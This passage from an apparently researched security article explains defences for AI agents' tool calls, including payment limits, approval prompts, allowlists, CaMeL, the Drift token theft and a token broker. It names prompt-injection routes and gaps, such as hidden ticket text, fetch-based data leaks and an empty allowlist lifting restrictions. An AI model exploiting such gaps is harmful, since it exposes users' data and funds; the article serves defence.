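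That extra check would stop Tom, but not text hidden in the customer's ticket, because Omar is on the list and the agent is working on Omar's request. Protection against that text has to come from the limits on the payment, the recipient and the amount.

The algorithm also checks each call separately and keeps no running total, so 20 refunds of $100 each will pass if one does. It checks that an idempotency key is present but not whether an earlier refund used the same key, so the payment system has to reject repeats. If a policy sets no limit for an argument, any value passes the authorization stage.

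The check also has to cover every route to the tool. In a program like Arcade's tutorial agent, it would go just before the line that sends the call to Arcade. If an agent can run its own code, that code might contact the payment system directly, so the check has to sit in a proxy that all the agent's traffic must pass through. Mellafe Zuvic describes using a proxy but tested only the check inside the application.

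### Other limits and what gets past them

Read-only tools don't let the agent change the systems they connect to. Supabase added a read-only mode to its MCP software because many people's main worry was that a model would delete or alter data. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main danger in that mode, since the agent can disclose whatever it reads. The "read-only" label can also be misleading, because a tool that fetches web pages changes nothing inside the company but sends each request to an outside server, and those requests can carry data.

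Supabase also tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using a second model to detect dangerous content. Both lowered the risk but didn't remove it. Supabase's firmest advice is to give agents test or anonymized data instead of production data. That wouldn't work for an agent that answers questions about last week's sales, but it could suit one that helps developers write queries.

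Human approval means a person must approve a change the model proposes before it is made. OpenAI's workspace agents request approval before writes by default, but builders can switch this to "Never ask" or choose a rule for each action, so a reviewer has to check each agent's setting. Requiring approval for writes doesn't limit what an agent can read. It also depends on the approver's attention, and Supabase expects people to tire of clicking. If a prompt shows only "Refund payment 1042?", Omar would miss a changed recipient even if he read it carefully, so the prompt should also show the recipient and the amount.

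The system must then run exactly what the person approved. OpenClaw stores the approved command and rejects later changes to it. But by default, OpenClaw runs commands on its host machine without requiring approval, because its defaults are meant for a single trusted operator. A team that shares the agent has to turn approval on. It also matters whose permissions the approval click uses, as Keycard's refused deletion in Linear showed.

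Letting fixed rules decide the ordinary cases can reduce tiredness. Refunds within the policy could go through automatically, and a manager could review the few that exceed it.

In many products, the closest thing to per-call authorization is a limit on arguments. OpenAI lets builders set constraints on one agent and lets administrators restrict the arguments of app actions for a whole workspace. A builder describes a constraint in ordinary language, and OpenAI's software turns it into a rule for the builder to review. The generated rule may differ from what the builder meant, so the builder should test it with a call that should be blocked.

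These limits work better for writes than for reads, because they do not filter the data a tool call returns. In OpenAI's example, blocking mailbox searches for the word "confidential" does not stop another search from returning an email that contains it.

An allowlist of outbound hosts stops the agent from sending data to an unlisted server. But Slack and GitHub have to be on the list if the agent works there, and anyone who can read its posts can receive the data. Allowing a file-sharing service generally allows every account on it, including an attacker's. An empty list also doesn't always block everything. In OpenClaw, an administrator who deletes the last permitted address for file and image inputs removes the restriction. To block all addresses, the administrator has to turn off fetching from web addresses.

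A team can also separate reading from acting. OpenClaw suggests using a reader agent, which has no tools, to summarize untrusted documents for the main agent. The summary is less likely to include hidden commands, but it could still repeat a false statement, such as a claim that the customer has changed bank accounts.

A research design called CaMeL goes further. As Dantuluri and Sundi describe it, CaMeL makes a plan from the trusted user's request and confines the agent to that plan, so a document the agent reads later cannot add a step. In a Slack thread, the program would first have to identify the trusted request, which the transcript in Arcade's tutorial does not mark.

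### When someone steals the token

These limits on the agent's own calls don't help if a thief uses its token directly. This happened to customers of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for business websites. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google that an attacker used Drift's tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems between August 8 and 18, 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

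The attacker had taken the tokens from Drift's cloud environment, according to a Salesloft statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The attacker didn't need to mislead the chat agent, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped the attack.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed account. The attacker first entered its Salesforce system on August 12 and copied the text of its support cases on August 17, in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the Drift connections on August 20, and Cloudflare learned on August 23 that the theft affected it.

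Customers had sometimes pasted passwords and keys into those support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no suspicious use of them. Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker's main aim was to collect such credentials. An inventory of what an agent can reach should therefore include secrets in the text it can read, because each one may give access to another system.

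The attacker also had tokens for Drift's email connection, but used them to read mail in only a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that the attacker could reach only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same company. An email connection with access to all of a company's mailboxes would have exposed far more.

After the theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its outside connections every week. This limits how long a stolen token works, but five days passed between the attacker's first entry and the main theft, so a weekly change could easily have come too late. Cloudflare also recommends giving each connection only the access it needs and restricting the network addresses that may use it. An address restriction can block a stolen token immediately if the thief connects from an address that isn't allowed.

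### Narrowing, binding and revoking credentials

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that combines several of these protections. It issues tokens to agents and checks every tool call outside the model. Each token lists the actions it permits, expires quickly, and works only for the program that received it. When an agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent, the broker issues a new token that can permit only the same actions or fewer.

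They compared this with passing one broad token to every agent:

| Protection | Test | Result with the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | A compromised sub-agent in 2,000 random setups, with 8,100 possible actions in each | It could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 under the broad token |
| Binding | Someone presents a stolen token from another program | Refused, unless they could also present the original program's identity |
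| Revoking | Someone uses a token derived from a revoked one | Refused |
| Resisting forgery | 200,000 random or altered tokens | None accepted |

The figure of 1.5 mostly reflects the setups, which gave each sub-agent a very small task. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of the reduction depends on how small the task is compared with the whole environment. The more useful finding is that a sub-agent's reach stays the same when the company connects more systems, while a broad token's reach grows with each one.

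The forgery result adds little evidence, because random guesses should fail against tokens that carry the same kind of keyed fingerprint Slack uses to sign events. The broker also blocked 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a token's limits or using it after it expired. Those results are better evidence because the attacks target mistakes a developer could plausibly make.

An agent like Priya's has no sub-agents, so its own token matters most, and narrowing access at each handover doesn't limit that token. Someone still has to decide what access each request needs. The model cannot make that decision, because a prompt injection could then bypass the limit.

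The revocation test shows that revoking one token also stops those derived from it, which ordinary OAuth token exchange does not guarantee. The test does not measure how long a revocation takes to reach every point that checks tokens in a large company. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, so the check itself would not noticeably slow an agent, though contacting a broker over a network would take longer.

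Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They did not test the prototype with a live model or connect it to any of the frameworks they reviewed. They have not released it, so other researchers cannot repeat the tests.

Binding might have protected Drift's customers if the attacker had obtained only the tokens. But the attacker had access to the cloud environment that held them. If the attacker could also have used the identities of Drift's programs from there, the attacker could have presented those identities with the stolen tokens, and the broker would have accepted the tokens.
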